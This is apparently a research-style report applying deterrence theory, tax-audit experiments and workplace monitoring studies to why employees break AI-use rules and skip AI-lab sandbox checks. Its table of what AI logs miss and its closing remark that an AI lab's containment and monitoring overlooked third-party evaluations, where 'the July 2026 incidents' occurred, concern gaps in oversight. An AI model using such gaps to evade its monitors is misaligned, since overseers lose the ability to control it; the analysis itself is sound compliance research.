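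Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When it did on early flights, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. Each safe return made the next sign of damage easier to accept. The engineers followed NASA's procedures throughout, but they gradually came to see more damage as normal. Vaughan concluded that they were not knowingly gambling with lives.

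Something similar could happen with a lab's operating procedures. Suppose 20 engineers often skip the check on a test sandbox, and each skipped check has a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm. Once each engineer has skipped 200 checks, any one of them has an 82% chance of never having caused harm, and will probably conclude that the check is a formality. But the team has skipped 4,000 checks in total, and the chance that at least one of them has caused harm is about 98%.

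Vaughan studied a single case, which she chose because it ended in disaster. Plenty of organisations probably let their standards drift without an accident, so her case can't show how dangerous such drift usually is. But it does suggest that asking experienced staff is a poor way to find out which checks are unnecessary.

### Does making compliance easier work?

If people break rules because compliance takes too much effort, an organisation can try to make it easier by supplying good approved tools, setting safe defaults, removing minor rules and granting exceptions quickly. Tax authorities do much the same with withholding and pre-filled returns. On a pre-filled return, the tax office enters the income that employers and banks have already reported, and the taxpayer only has to confirm or correct it.

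The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that for 2014 to 2016, taxpayers misreported about 1% of income subject to both withholding and substantial reporting by third parties, 6% of income with substantial reporting but no withholding, and 55% of income with little or no reporting and no withholding. Third-party reporting makes honesty easy, but it also makes evasion easy to catch. The drop from 55% to 6%, which is most of the improvement, may therefore come from fear of detection. The drop from 6% to 1% is a better guide to what withholding adds, although the types of income also differ.

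The closest AI equivalent of withholding is a default that lets people comply without having to do anything. A lab can build test sandboxes that stay offline unless two people deliberately open a connection. A deployer can install a filter that removes sensitive data from prompts before they leave the employee's computer. Nirschl and colleagues recommend such a filter where an organisation can't run its own model.

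If a test record is pre-filled with "internet access: off", a busy engineer will tend to sign it even when the connection is on. The record should take the setting directly from the sandbox, just as the tax office fills in a person's wage using the employer's figures.

The best-known remedy for shadow AI is to give staff an approved tool. Netskope, which sells software that monitors employees' use of cloud services, published data on its customers in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report*. Over a year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. Another vendor, Cognetryx, cites Netskope in a blog post for a steeper fall in health care, from 82% to 32%, and attributes it to the managed tools.

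However, the number of people using AI in Netskope's average organisation tripled over the same year. For every 100 users at the start, 78 used personal accounts. A year later there were 300 users, and 47% of them, or 141, used personal accounts. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from different organisations, but it suggests that the number of people using personal accounts rose by about 80%. The percentage could have fallen without anyone giving up a personal account, if most of the new users started on managed ones.

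Violations of data policies doubled to an average of 223 a month per organisation. If organisations detected the same share of violations in both years, total harm rose but violations per user fell by about a third. They may not have, and Netskope thinks the count is too low because half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policies for these tools.

Aona AI, another vendor, reports a much sharper drop at one unnamed customer, from 446 unapproved prompts to 32 within 30 days. But the customer blocked unwanted platforms and added controls to the tools employees could already use, so supplying an approved tool doesn't explain the drop. Blocking would also reduce the number of recorded prompts if employees had just moved to their phones.

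None of these comparisons has a control group, so they can't separate the effect of the tool from the effects of blocking, new training or a change in who uses AI. An employer could learn more by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff three months before the rest. At the end of the three months, it could survey all staff anonymously, and the survey would have to ask about AI use on personal phones. If 40% of the staff still waiting reported using an unapproved tool in the past month, compared with 25% of those with the new tool, the 15-point difference would be a fair estimate of the tool's effect.

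The case for quick exceptions rests on interviews and common sense. An exception that takes three weeks to approve is useless for a report due on Friday. The employees who borrowed logins while they waited for access had this problem. But even a fast process will fail if people are afraid to use it. One software professional in the study by Cha and colleagues described a use of AI to their employer only in vague terms, fearing that more detail would lead to restrictions.

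Employees also need to see that someone acts on complaints about a bad rule. Eight of the employees whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed said the security concerns they raised went unnoticed. People who have given up on changing a rule may find it simpler to work around it.

### Rules that have to cost time

Some safety rules can't be made quick. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes time because the testers have to try many approaches, and a faster test may be worse. A second engineer who reviews a risky change in ten seconds adds almost no protection. A lab that judged such rules by how little they annoyed people would weaken the ones it needs most.

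Kirlappos and colleagues argue that security experts cannot simply ask for extra effort because security is important, and that measures people find unusable will not work as intended, however good they are on paper. This is convincing for a password system that wastes time without making anyone safer, but less so for a test that is valuable because it is thorough.

A better response is to use the compliance budget where compliance matters most, as Beautement and colleagues recommend, by removing minor demands to make room for important ones. The analyst's employer should drop the prompt log so that she keeps removing the names. Likewise, a lab that wants its engineers to spend an hour verifying a sandbox should stop asking them to fill in forms that nobody reads.

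The lab can also schedule the hour the check takes, so that doing it doesn't make the engineer late and a manager has less reason to encourage skipping it. Better still, the lab can set up the software so that the test won't start until someone has completed the check.

A company in a hurry can cut the hour scheduled for a check, and an engineer can mark the check as done without looking. Making the check easier will not solve either problem if the check is valuable because it takes time. Compliance then depends more on whether anyone would notice a careless check and what would happen to the person responsible.

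## What does deterrence theory predict when most people break a rule?

Deterrence theory predicts that a rule most people break will tend to stay broken. A security team that can pursue only a few cases a month poses little threat to any one violator when there are many, although the same team could easily enforce the rule if few people broke it. The theory also suggests ways to restore compliance without heavier sanctions or a larger team, but they work only for violations the team can see.

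### From crime to tax

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) analysed lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. In his model, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other ways of spending the same time. Utility measures how much someone values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery.

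Becker also asked how much enforcement is worthwhile. Catching offenders costs money, and most punishments other than fines hurt people besides the offender, so the best policy may leave some offences unpunished. An employer faces a similar trade-off, because investigating employees takes time and dismissing a good engineer means losing her work.

In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's model to tax. Ramirez-Zamudio, López-Pérez and Abanto-Aranda, in *A review of tax deterrence and tax morale*, set out the derivation. A taxpayer earns an income W, which the tax office doesn't know. She declares an amount X and pays tax on it at the rate t. With probability p, the tax office audits her and discovers her true income, and she pays a penalty at the rate f on the income she hid, which is W − X. The function U gives the utility of the money she has left. She chooses X to maximise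 her expected utility:

$$(1-p)\,U(W-tX) + p\,U\big(W-tX-f(W-X)\big)$$

The first term covers the case where nobody audits her, and the second covers an audit. If she is caught, she pays f on the hidden income instead of t, so f must be larger than t to be a penalty.

To see when she will cheat, start from complete honesty and suppose she hides one dollar. She saves t for certain and pays f with probability p, so her expected gain is t − pf. Differentiating the formula with respect to X, and then setting X equal to W, gives the same answer:

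$$(pf-t)\,U'(W-tW)$$

U′ is the value of one more dollar, which is always positive. If pf is less than t, the whole expression is negative, so she is better off declaring slightly less than her full income. She hides some income even if she dislikes risk, because the risk on a single dollar is tiny, and her dislike of risk affects only how much she hides.

This condition is demanding, since with a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, complete honesty requires an audit probability of at least 50%. The model predicts that raising either the audit probability or the penalty rate reduces evasion. A higher tax rate could increase or reduce evasion, because each hidden dollar saves more tax, but the higher tax also makes the taxpayer poorer, and a poorer taxpayer may be less willing to gamble.

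### The employee's choice

A taxpayer can hide any fraction of her income, but an employee usually either breaks a rule or doesn't. She breaks it when

$$b > ps + m$$

Here b is what she gains from the violation, such as the value of the time it saves. The probability of detection she perceives is p, and the cost of the sanction to her is s. The moral or social cost m, such as guilt or the disapproval of colleagues, doesn't depend on whether the employer finds out.

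Suppose the violation is worth $25 to her and the sanction would cost her $500. If m is zero, she complies only when p is above 5%. If m is $20 because breaking the rule makes her feel bad, she complies when p is above 1%. An approved chatbot reduces b, because she then gains from the forbidden one only what it does better.

The inequality treats a 1% chance of losing $500 as equal to losing $5 for certain, so doubling p has the same effect as doubling s. Becker showed that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Severity matters more to people who dislike risk, and probability matters more to people who enjoy it. Judges commonly believe that probability matters more, which in Becker's model implies that offenders like taking risks. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) offers a simpler explanation, which is that people give too little weight to the distant future and to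 small chances of disaster.

### Why common violation sustains itself

So far p has been fixed, but if the security team can handle only a limited number of cases, p depends on how many people break the rule. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, each of whom decides once a month whether to paste customer data into a public chatbot. The team can see who does it but has time to pursue only 10 cases a month, which it picks at random. As before, b is $25, s is $500 and m is zero.

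| Violators in a month | Detection probability | Expected sanction | Better choice for each employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | $5 | Violate |
| 500 | 2% | $10 | Violate |
| 200 | 5% | $25 | No difference |
| 100 | 10% | $50 | Comply |
| 10 or fewer | 100% | $500 | Comply |

If everyone violates the rule, nobody has a reason to stop. Full compliance is also stable, because the team would certainly pursue a lone violator. Violation spreads when there are more than 200 violators and dies out when there are fewer. The same people with the same rule, sanction and security team could therefore end up in either state, depending on how many were violating at the start.

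Kleiman calls this enforcement swamping. His example is a car park where 1,000 commuters can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket, and a single attendant can write 100 tickets a day. When everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is $3, which is less than the $10 fee, so they keep doing it.

Real employees gain different amounts from violating, which weakens the result but doesn't eliminate it. If those gains are spread evenly from $0 to $50, about 890 people violate in the bad state instead of 1,000, because the rest gain too little. The tipping point falls to about 110 violators, so good compliance is more fragile.

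A sudden shock can also push a firm out of the good state. Suppose that in the original example only a handful of people break the rule, until a deadline leads 250 to do it in the same month. The detection probability falls to 4%, and anyone who notices has a reason to join in. Bekar and Carlaw (2022), in *A Dynamic Theory of Deterrence and Compliance*, model this feedback and find that it can produce waves of high and low crime. Kleiman thought offenders would rarely swamp a well-enforced rule, because they would have to coordinate. But if a popular new chatbot came out, hundreds of employees could be tempted to break an AI rule in the same week without coordinating.

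The feedback also makes enforcement look useless when it is merely insufficient. If the firm quadruples its capacity to 40 cases a month, the expected sanction rises to only $20 and all 1,000 people keep violating. Its managers might reasonably conclude that sanctions don't work, when a capacity of just over 50 cases would have made the expected sanction larger than the gain from violating for everyone. Once people had started complying, the firm would have had almost nobody left to punish and could have gone back to a capacity of 10 cases.

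### Enforcing on one group at a time

A firm that can't expand its team could raise the sanction above $2,500, but that might be illegal or grossly unfair. Kleiman proposes concentrating enforcement instead. The firm announces that from next month it will pursue violations by a named group of 150 people before anyone else's. Even if all 150 violate, each has a 10 in 150 (6.7%) chance of being caught and an expected sanction of about $33. Complying is therefore better for each of them, whatever the others do.

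Once these 150 people comply, they use none of the 10 cases, so the firm can add another 150. It has to keep the original group at the front of the queue, or they will soon start violating again. After six rounds, 900 people comply. The remaining 100 face a 10% chance of detection without any special treatment, so they comply too.

In a 2009 blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman reduces the argument to two people. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one of them per round. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of the penalty. The expected cost is $7.50, less than the cost of complying, so both violate. The authority then announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too and the authority punishes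 nobody.

The announcement matters because a change from 1% to 6.7% is hard to notice. Someone in the group who broke the rule every month would go 15 months, on average, between sanctions. Kleiman argues that people adapt much faster to near certainty than to intermediate probabilities, which is a reason to begin with a smaller group. With 20 people, each person's chance of being sanctioned is 50% a month even if they all break the rule. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* is a systematic review of police programmes that work this way. It stresses communicating the threat to people directly and personally, and likens deterrence to advertising.

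But the firm has to be able to carry out its threat. Suppose it tells all 1,000 staff that it will punish every violation, when it can pursue only 10. If enough staff believe the threat, almost everyone will comply, and the firm will be able to pursue the few who don't. Otherwise, most violators will escape punishment and take the firm's next warning less seriously.

Any way of choosing the group works in theory, as long as people can tell whether they are in it. Kleiman suggests starting with the front of the car park, or with the lowest licence plate numbers. Employees would probably resent an alphabetical list. A firm could more easily defend starting with the department that handles the most sensitive data.

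*The Dynamics of Deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) develops the theory formally, but a model can't show that it works on real people. Kleiman's evidence for that comes from cases in criminal justice, including a programme that punished people on probation for failing drug tests. Drug tests detect violations, but most employers have no comparable way to detect what their staff type into their own phones.

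### Watching past violators more closely

An employer can also concentrate enforcement on people it has already caught. Winston Harrington proposed a model of this kind in 1988 to explain why firms complied with pollution rules. According to *Regulatory dealing*, firms complied a significant portion of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

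Harrington proposed sorting firms by their records. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe a model with two groups of firms, which the regulator inspects at different rates and fines by different amounts. A violation can move a firm into the stricter group, and a good record can move it back.

A workplace version shows where the extra compliance comes from. Suppose the firm can detect violations only by checking someone's work, and it can do 100 checks a month. The sanction is mild, costing the employee $50, and b is still $25. If the firm checks its 1,000 staff at random, each has a 10% chance of being checked and an expected sanction of $5, which is less than b, so they all violate.

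Now the firm keeps a watch list. It adds anyone it catches and removes anyone on the list who passes a check. Each month it makes 50 checks among the 250 people on the list and 50 among the 750 who are not, so a listed employee has a one in five chance of being checked and everyone else has a one in 15 chance.

A listed employee who keeps violating gains $25 a month and loses $10 in expected sanctions, for a net gain of $15 a month. If she complies, she gains nothing until she passes a check, which takes five months on average. She can then violate for an average of 15 months before the firm catches her, which earns her $375 less one $50 sanction, or $325. Over the full 20 months, that averages $16.25 a month, which is more than $15, so she complies while she is on the list.

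The expected sanction on the list is only $10, well below the $25 she could gain. She complies because a clean check frees her to break the rule later. This raises compliance from zero to 25% without more checks or heavier sanctions, but three-quarters of the staff still break the rule at any given time. Harrington's method can explain why people comply more than the odds of punishment seem to justify, but it is a less promising way to restore a rule that the firm needs nearly everyone to follow.

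The result also depends on facts an employer is unlikely to know. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold without his assumptions that firms are identical and their compliance costs are known. In the workplace example, anyone who gained more than $30 from the violation would ignore the watch list. When Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in a laboratory, people's behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicted. They could explain the difference by assuming that people are only partly rational, which seems likely to be true of employees too.

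*Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the pollution puzzle, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. A security team could make a similar bargain by overlooking harmless uses of an unapproved chatbot as long as staff keep customer data out of it. But an informal bargain may be hard to distinguish from the managerial tolerance that encourages violations.

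### Why people comply more than the odds justify

Tax evasion is also less common than the deterrence model predicts. Ramirez-Zamudio and his co-authors compared eight countries using 2018 data and found that six audited fewer than 1% of registered taxpayers. For the United States, they estimated the expected penalty at 0.03% of undeclared income, or about 0.15% including the tax that a caught evader would also owe. Because this is far below the average tax rate of 18.4%, the model predicts that everyone who can hide income will hide some. Yet they estimate that Americans evaded only about 10% of the income tax they owed.

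A strong dislike of risk could explain some of this honesty, but probably not enough. Luttmer and Singhal cite a calculation for the United States in which moderately risk-averse taxpayers would declare only 13% of their income. In 2001, the self-employed and other owners of unincorporated non-farm businesses declared about 43%. The model matches that figure only if people are so cautious that they would refuse a coin toss that could either double their income or cut it by 16%.

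One explanation for the gap is that the audit rate understates the chance of being caught. Employers' reports expose hidden wages even if the tax office audits hardly anyone. Tax offices also audit many returns because they look suspicious, so evaders are more likely to be audited than the average taxpayer.

The rival explanation is tax morale, which corresponds to m in the workplace inequality. Allingham and Sandmo conceded that their theory might give "too little attention to nonpecuniary factors". The best evidence for morale comes from income that nobody else reports to the tax office. A Danish audit study found that people declared 80–95% of most types of such income, though true compliance was probably lower because auditors can't find everything. Luttmer and Singhal judge from mixed evidence that enforcement is the main reason people pay and that morale also contributes meaningfully.

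Some employees also obey AI rules that they could probably break without being punished. If about one in 50 violations is punished, a $500 penalty has an expected cost of only $10 per violation. Yet in PagerDuty's survey, about a third of the office workers who had used AI at work said they had never used a tool they believed was off limits. These workers may have little use for the forbidden tools, feel bound by the rule, or think their employer sees more than it does.

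An employer needs to know whether people comply because they are monitored or because they think the rule is right, since the reason affects what they will do if monitoring changes. Many people who comply because the firm logs their work laptops will stop as soon as they can use a personal phone. People who think the rule is right should behave much the same on either device. An anonymous survey that asks about each device separately would help to distinguish these motives.

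### What the models leave out

People often misjudge the odds of punishment. Tyler (2024), a social psychologist, argues that experiencing a sanction changes people's estimate of those odds. A firm that quietly raises the true detection probability from 1% to 10% may therefore change nothing for months.

In the two-state example, a mistaken belief can also become true because people act on it. If all 1,000 employees wrongly think the detection probability is 6%, they all comply, and the team can then pursue any lone violator with certainty. If employees at a firm with good compliance hear that nobody enforces the rule, and more than 200 act on the rumour, breaking the rule becomes the better choice. Employers should therefore count the cases they pursue and also ask staff what they think would happen if they broke a rule.

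The workplace examples also count every violation equally, although some do far more harm than others. Becker's model includes the damage from offences, and taking it into account can make enforcement easier. Suppose only 100 of the firm's 1,000 violators paste in customer data, while the other 900 use the chatbot to reword harmless emails. If the team reserves its 10 cases for customer data, those 100 people face a detection probability of 10% and an expected sanction of $50. The firm can stop the dangerous violations at once, without working through the staff group by group. However, it openly stops enforcing the rest of the rule, so it may do better to repeal that part.

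The most serious omission for AI rules concerns violations that an employer can't see. Suppose an employee in the announced group of 150 can use the chatbot on her own phone with no risk of detection, but the inconvenience costs her $10. Before the announcement she used her work laptop, because the expected sanction was only $5. The announcement raises that sanction to $33, so she switches to her phone and still comes out $15 ahead. The firm's logs now contain no violations, but the customer data passes through a device the firm doesn't control.

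Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, found the same danger in a model of polluting firms that can choose how easy they are to monitor. More frequent inspections or heavier penalties can lead these firms to make themselves harder to inspect, and may even make their pollution worse. More thorough inspections lead firms to make themselves easier to inspect, and Heyes recommends that regulators favour this approach. For an employer, this suggests that carefully reviewing a few pieces of finished work, and asking the employee how she produced them, may be better than scanning everyone's laptop every hour. Such a review has some chance of revealing what she did on her phone.

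The same limit applies to sandbox checks at AI labs. Software can detect a skipped check almost every time, so a modest sanction should be enough to prevent skipping. But if p for a careless check is close to zero, ps stays small even with a very large sanction, and an engineer's care depends mostly on m and the time she would save by rushing.

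## Does monitoring make people comply?

Monitoring usually makes people comply more, but mainly with the part of a rule that the monitor can see. It works best when a violation leaves a record that the violator doesn't control, and when people expect someone to act on that record. The strongest evidence comes from tax, because governments have randomly chosen whom to audit and whom to warn. There are fewer workplace studies, but most also find that monitoring increases compliance. No published experiment appears to have tested whether monitoring makes people follow AI rules, so employers have to rely on the tax and workplace evidence.

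### Records that someone else keeps

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers to measure how much less people evade tax when a third party, such as an employer or bank, also reports their income. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Auditors found almost no evasion (about 0.3%) on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. People still declared most of this income, which is why Luttmer and Singhal cite the study as evidence of tax morale.

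The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income that third parties reported, presumably because there was so little evasion left to deter.

Receipts can work like third-party reports. A Chilean firm pays 19% value added tax (VAT) on the difference between its sales and its costs. A bakery that buys flour wants a receipt from the mill so that it can deduct the cost and pay less tax. That receipt is also evidence of the mill's sale. But a customer who buys a loaf has no use for a receipt, so the bakery can leave the sale out of its books.

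*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether this paper trail deters evasion. The Chilean tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly selected firms, telling them it had chosen them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. If firms had been evading equally on sales to consumers and sales to other firms, the letter should have had more effect on sales to other firms, because an audit exposes evasion on those sales more easily.

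The letter affected declared sales to consumers more than declared sales to other firms. Among firms that sold to both, the share declaring more consumer sales than a year earlier rose by 1.33 percentage points because of the letter. The equivalent change for sales to other firms was 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. The most likely explanation is that firms were already fairly honest about sales that left a receipt.

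Most of these firms kept their records in handwritten books, which officials saw only during an audit. The records could deter evasion even if no one routinely read them, as long as firms thought someone might read them.

The records had much less effect where that threat was weak. In a second experiment, the authority picked 5,600 very small firms it suspected of evasion and warned half of them of a coming audit. The warned firms' suppliers became about four percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while their customers became no more likely to do so. The warned firms now wanted their purchases recorded, which forced their suppliers to declare the matching sales. An earthquake disrupted the audits, so this result rests on the trading partners of only 1,527 firms. But it supports Pomeranz's conclusion that a paper trail does not enforce compliance on its own.

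### Warning people that someone will look

In an early experiment with audit letters in 1995, Minnesota told 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, compares the change in what these people reported since the previous year with the change among similar people who received no letter.

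*The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), the state's own report, gives figures for people with incomes of up to $100,000. Those with business or farm income who paid tax in quarterly instalments had the most opportunity to evade. The letter led them to report $2,004 more income and pay $186 more state tax, an increase of almost 10%. Everyone else in this income range reported $670 more income and paid $36 more tax.

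People with incomes above $100,000 seem to have reacted differently. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) report that these taxpayers' declared income fell sharply relative to the control group's. The researchers suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation and the tax return as their opening offer. Someone who expects to split the difference has a reason to declare less income at first.

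This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the letter made high earners comply less is weaker than its fame suggests. Coleman estimated an average fall of $1,945, but the standard error was almost $30,000 because a few people's incomes had changed enormously. A test that gives less weight to such extremes did find a negative effect. Yet 21% of the high earners who received the letter declared additional income of certain kinds, such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13% of those who didn't receive it. The letter probably made some high earners more honest and others less honest.

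The same could happen at an AI lab. A team that expects to argue with its auditors might admit only the violations that the auditors could prove. It would have less reason to withhold the others if it didn't expect an argument.

Minnesota also offered 3,448 taxpayers extra help by telephone, including advice on federal tax. Only 14% of them called, and the offer had no detectable effect on what they paid. The state had improved its ordinary phone service for everyone that year, so the result doesn't show that help is useless. But it is a reason to doubt that an AI help desk could replace checks.

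Threatening letters from tax authorities generally have modest effects. In Pomeranz's comparison, they raised payments or declared income by 0.5% in Denmark, 1.9% among the smallest Chilean firms and 8% among middle-income self-employed Minnesotans. The effect depends partly on how much evasion there is to deter, so an AI rule that most people break may leave more room for improvement than Danish income tax did.

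Researchers in these experiments can't observe evasion directly because, as Mascagni (2016) notes in *From the Lab to the Field*, tax returns contain only what the tax office knows. They infer that evasion has fallen when declared income rises. It is riskier for an employer to infer better compliance from a drop in logged violations after announcing new monitoring, because the violations may have moved somewhere the logs don't cover.

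### How long the effect lasts

In Chile, the median firm's VAT payments rose by about 12% after the tax authority's letter, then declined. After about 15 months, they matched those of firms that had received no letter. The authority had not increased the number of audits to match its letters. Pomeranz warns that tax offices can't rely on such letters indefinitely, because the letters may lose credibility if the offices don't follow up.

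Real audits have longer effects. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Advani, Elming and Shaw studied a British programme that randomly audited more than 53,000 tax returns. Audits raised the tax people reported for about five years afterwards, and more than 60% of the revenue came from this later increase rather than from the audit itself.

The three economists think the effect lasts because an audit gives the tax office information. Once auditors have found that someone rents out a flat, that person can't easily leave the rent off next year's return. Two findings support this explanation. The effects lasted longer for stable sources of income, and only people whom auditors had caught making errors changed their behaviour.

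Audits of AI use could have similar effects when they reveal a habit. If an auditor finds that a team drafts its weekly client report with a forbidden chatbot, the security team can check that report in later months. Learning that someone once pasted a spreadsheet into one is less useful, because the security team still doesn't know where to look next.

The American evidence is less encouraging. *Deterrence and Beyond* (Costello, 2022) reviews a study in which random audits raised reported taxable income by an average of 2.9% for at least six years. But self-employed people, who have the most opportunity to evade taxes, reported much more income for only two years. Their reported income then fell, and by the fifth and sixth years they were reporting less than people who had never been audited.

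Another study in Costello's review followed self-employed people whom the tax office had strategically selected for audit. Those who had to pay more tax after the audit reported 64% more income the next year. Those who didn't reported 15% less the next year and 21% less after three years. Some of them may have learned that the auditors couldn't find what they were hiding. But the two groups probably differed in other ways too, since audit outcomes weren't random. The British study also found no such decline.

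Even so, a careless audit could be worse than none. Suppose an employee has used a forbidden chatbot on her phone every day for a month, and her employer then checks her laptop logs and tells her she has a clean record. She now knows that her employer can't see what she does on her phone, which she may only have suspected before.

### Monitoring at work

An employer can watch people much more often than a tax office can. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor, 2002) describes an experiment at an American company that telephoned people to ask for donations. Employees earned more if they obtained more pledges, so they had a reason to record refusals as pledges. The company called back some of the supposed donors and told employees about the false pledges it found.

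During the experiment, the company secretly varied how many of the false pledges it mentioned. When it mentioned fewer, employees had reason to think that monitoring had weakened, but the researchers could still measure the cheating. A significant share of employees cheated more in response, while many others didn't react. Those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair and uncaring.

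The company was still checking calls during these periods, but a change in how often employees heard about the results was enough to change how some of them behaved. A security team that reads its AI logs every day but never speaks to anyone about them could therefore get little more compliance than one that never reads them.

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands before and after contact with patients, but they often do so less than half the time. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units that introduced electronic badges to record whether individual caregivers had cleaned their hands.

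Compliance rose sharply when the monitoring began, then gradually declined over the three and a half years of the study. Units with better compliance at the start improved more. Monitoring may therefore help least when staff mostly ignore their employer's AI policy, even though those employers need it most.

Some units later stopped using the badges, and their compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. Perhaps staff had come to see hand-washing as something they did for the badge. The units weren't chosen at random, so hospitals may also have stopped monitoring where managers had already lost interest in hygiene. Either way, a lab that plans to monitor its engineers' sandbox checks for six months and then rely on habit is taking a risk.

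Like a sandbox check, hand-washing is quick and tedious, and skipping it usually does no visible harm. Any harm that does result falls on someone else. But a badge can register that a nurse used the soap dispenser without registering whether she washed properly, just as a record of a completed sandbox check doesn't show how well it was done.

### The hidden cost of control

Monitoring might also make people less willing to do more than they have to. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a two-player laboratory game. The worker starts with 120 points and decides how many to give to the boss, who receives double that number. Before the worker decides, the boss can require a minimum gift or leave the choice free.

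Workers gave an average of about 17.5 points when the boss imposed a minimum of 10, and about 23 when the boss could have imposed it but didn't. The minimum forced the most selfish workers to give something, but many of the others took it as a sign of distrust and gave less. With a minimum of 20 points, workers gave about 25 when it was imposed and 27 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance, so imposing the minimum left the boss no better off.

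*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants in total. Workers again resented control, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The resentment seems to be real but less harmful than the original result suggested, at least in this game.

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2016) found that monitoring paid work can worsen behaviour that isn't monitored. They hired students to identify euro coins, and checked some students' work and penalised mistakes. The checks improved accuracy only when the penalties were large, but monitored students were less punctual whatever the penalty. They seem to have retaliated by being late because nobody was monitoring punctuality.

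Too much auditing may also reduce tax compliance. Costello cites a comparison of rich countries in which compliance rose with the audit rate up to a point and then fell. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because countries with a lot of evasion may carry out more audits in response.

Monitoring raises the detection probability p in the workplace inequality but may lower the moral cost m. Suppose an employee gains $25 from using a forbidden chatbot on her work laptop. She would gain only $15 from using it on her phone, which is less convenient, but nobody could detect it there. The sanction would cost her $500, and her moral cost of breaking the rule is $18.

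With a 1% chance of detection on the laptop, breaking the rule there costs her $5 in expected punishment and $18 in guilt. That $23 is less than she gains, so she goes ahead. The employer then introduces logs that raise the chance to 3%, which brings the total to $33, more than she gains. Using her phone would still cost her $18 in guilt for a gain of $15, so she stops using the chatbot altogether. But if she feels so insulted by the logs that her guilt falls to $12, she will switch to the phone and keep using the chatbot.

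The loss of voluntary effort matters most for rules that depend on people doing more than the minimum. An employee can fully comply with a ban on pasting customer data into chatbots just by not doing it. But an engineer who tests a model for dangerous capabilities is most valuable when she follows up something odd that isn't on her checklist. If her lab responds to a few careless testers by requiring everyone to log at least 10 hours per test, it may get 10 hours from people who would willingly have spent 20.

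### What AI logs can and can't see

Automatic records of AI use resemble third-party reports because the employee doesn't write them, but they are usually less informative. A bank tells the tax office how much interest someone earned, whereas a network log may show only that an employee's laptop contacted an AI service at 10:15. The limits listed in the table for the first three kinds of record come mainly from Canale and Soulis.

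| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | A device on the company network connected to an AI service | Which program made the connection, laptops on other networks, and models that run on the laptop itself |
| Software inventory | Which AI products are on the device | Short home-made programs that need no installation |
| Device scan | Which program is in contact with an AI service and whether it also runs commands | Programs that run only briefly, and devices without the scanner |
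| Account log of an approved tool | What the employee typed, if the employer keeps prompts | Everything she types elsewhere |

Detectors can also mistake ordinary software for an AI agent. An agent typically stays connected to a remote service while it runs commands on the computer, but so do some programs that install updates. Canale and Soulis built harmless copies of their test agents that behaved the same way but contacted services unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every copy. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none.

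Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 laptops run an unapproved agent. A detector that flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce 45 correct flags and about 48 false ones. The share of false flags is smaller when most people break the rule, but it grows as compliance improves.

Personal phones are a larger gap, and when monitoring covers only part of an activity, people may cheat more in the rest. In the United States, a tax report called Form 1099-K gives the tax office a record of the card and online payments that a business receives. According to Costello, after the form was introduced, the sales that businesses declared rose by up to 24%, but the expenses they claimed rose by 13%, especially in an "other" category that is hard to verify. Some businesses apparently overstated their expenses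 to offset the higher sales they declared.

An employer could test whether its logs have the same effect by introducing them in randomly chosen departments first. After three months, it would anonymously survey staff in all departments about their AI use on laptops and phones. Suppose 20% of staff in the monitored departments report a violation on their laptops, compared with 35% elsewhere. On phones, suppose the figures are 25% and 15%. The increase on phones would then offset about two-thirds of the apparent improvement on laptops.

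Work at an outside testing firm can escape an AI lab's monitoring, much as messages on a personal phone can escape an employer's. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It acknowledges that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The July 2026 incidents occurred in third-party evaluations.

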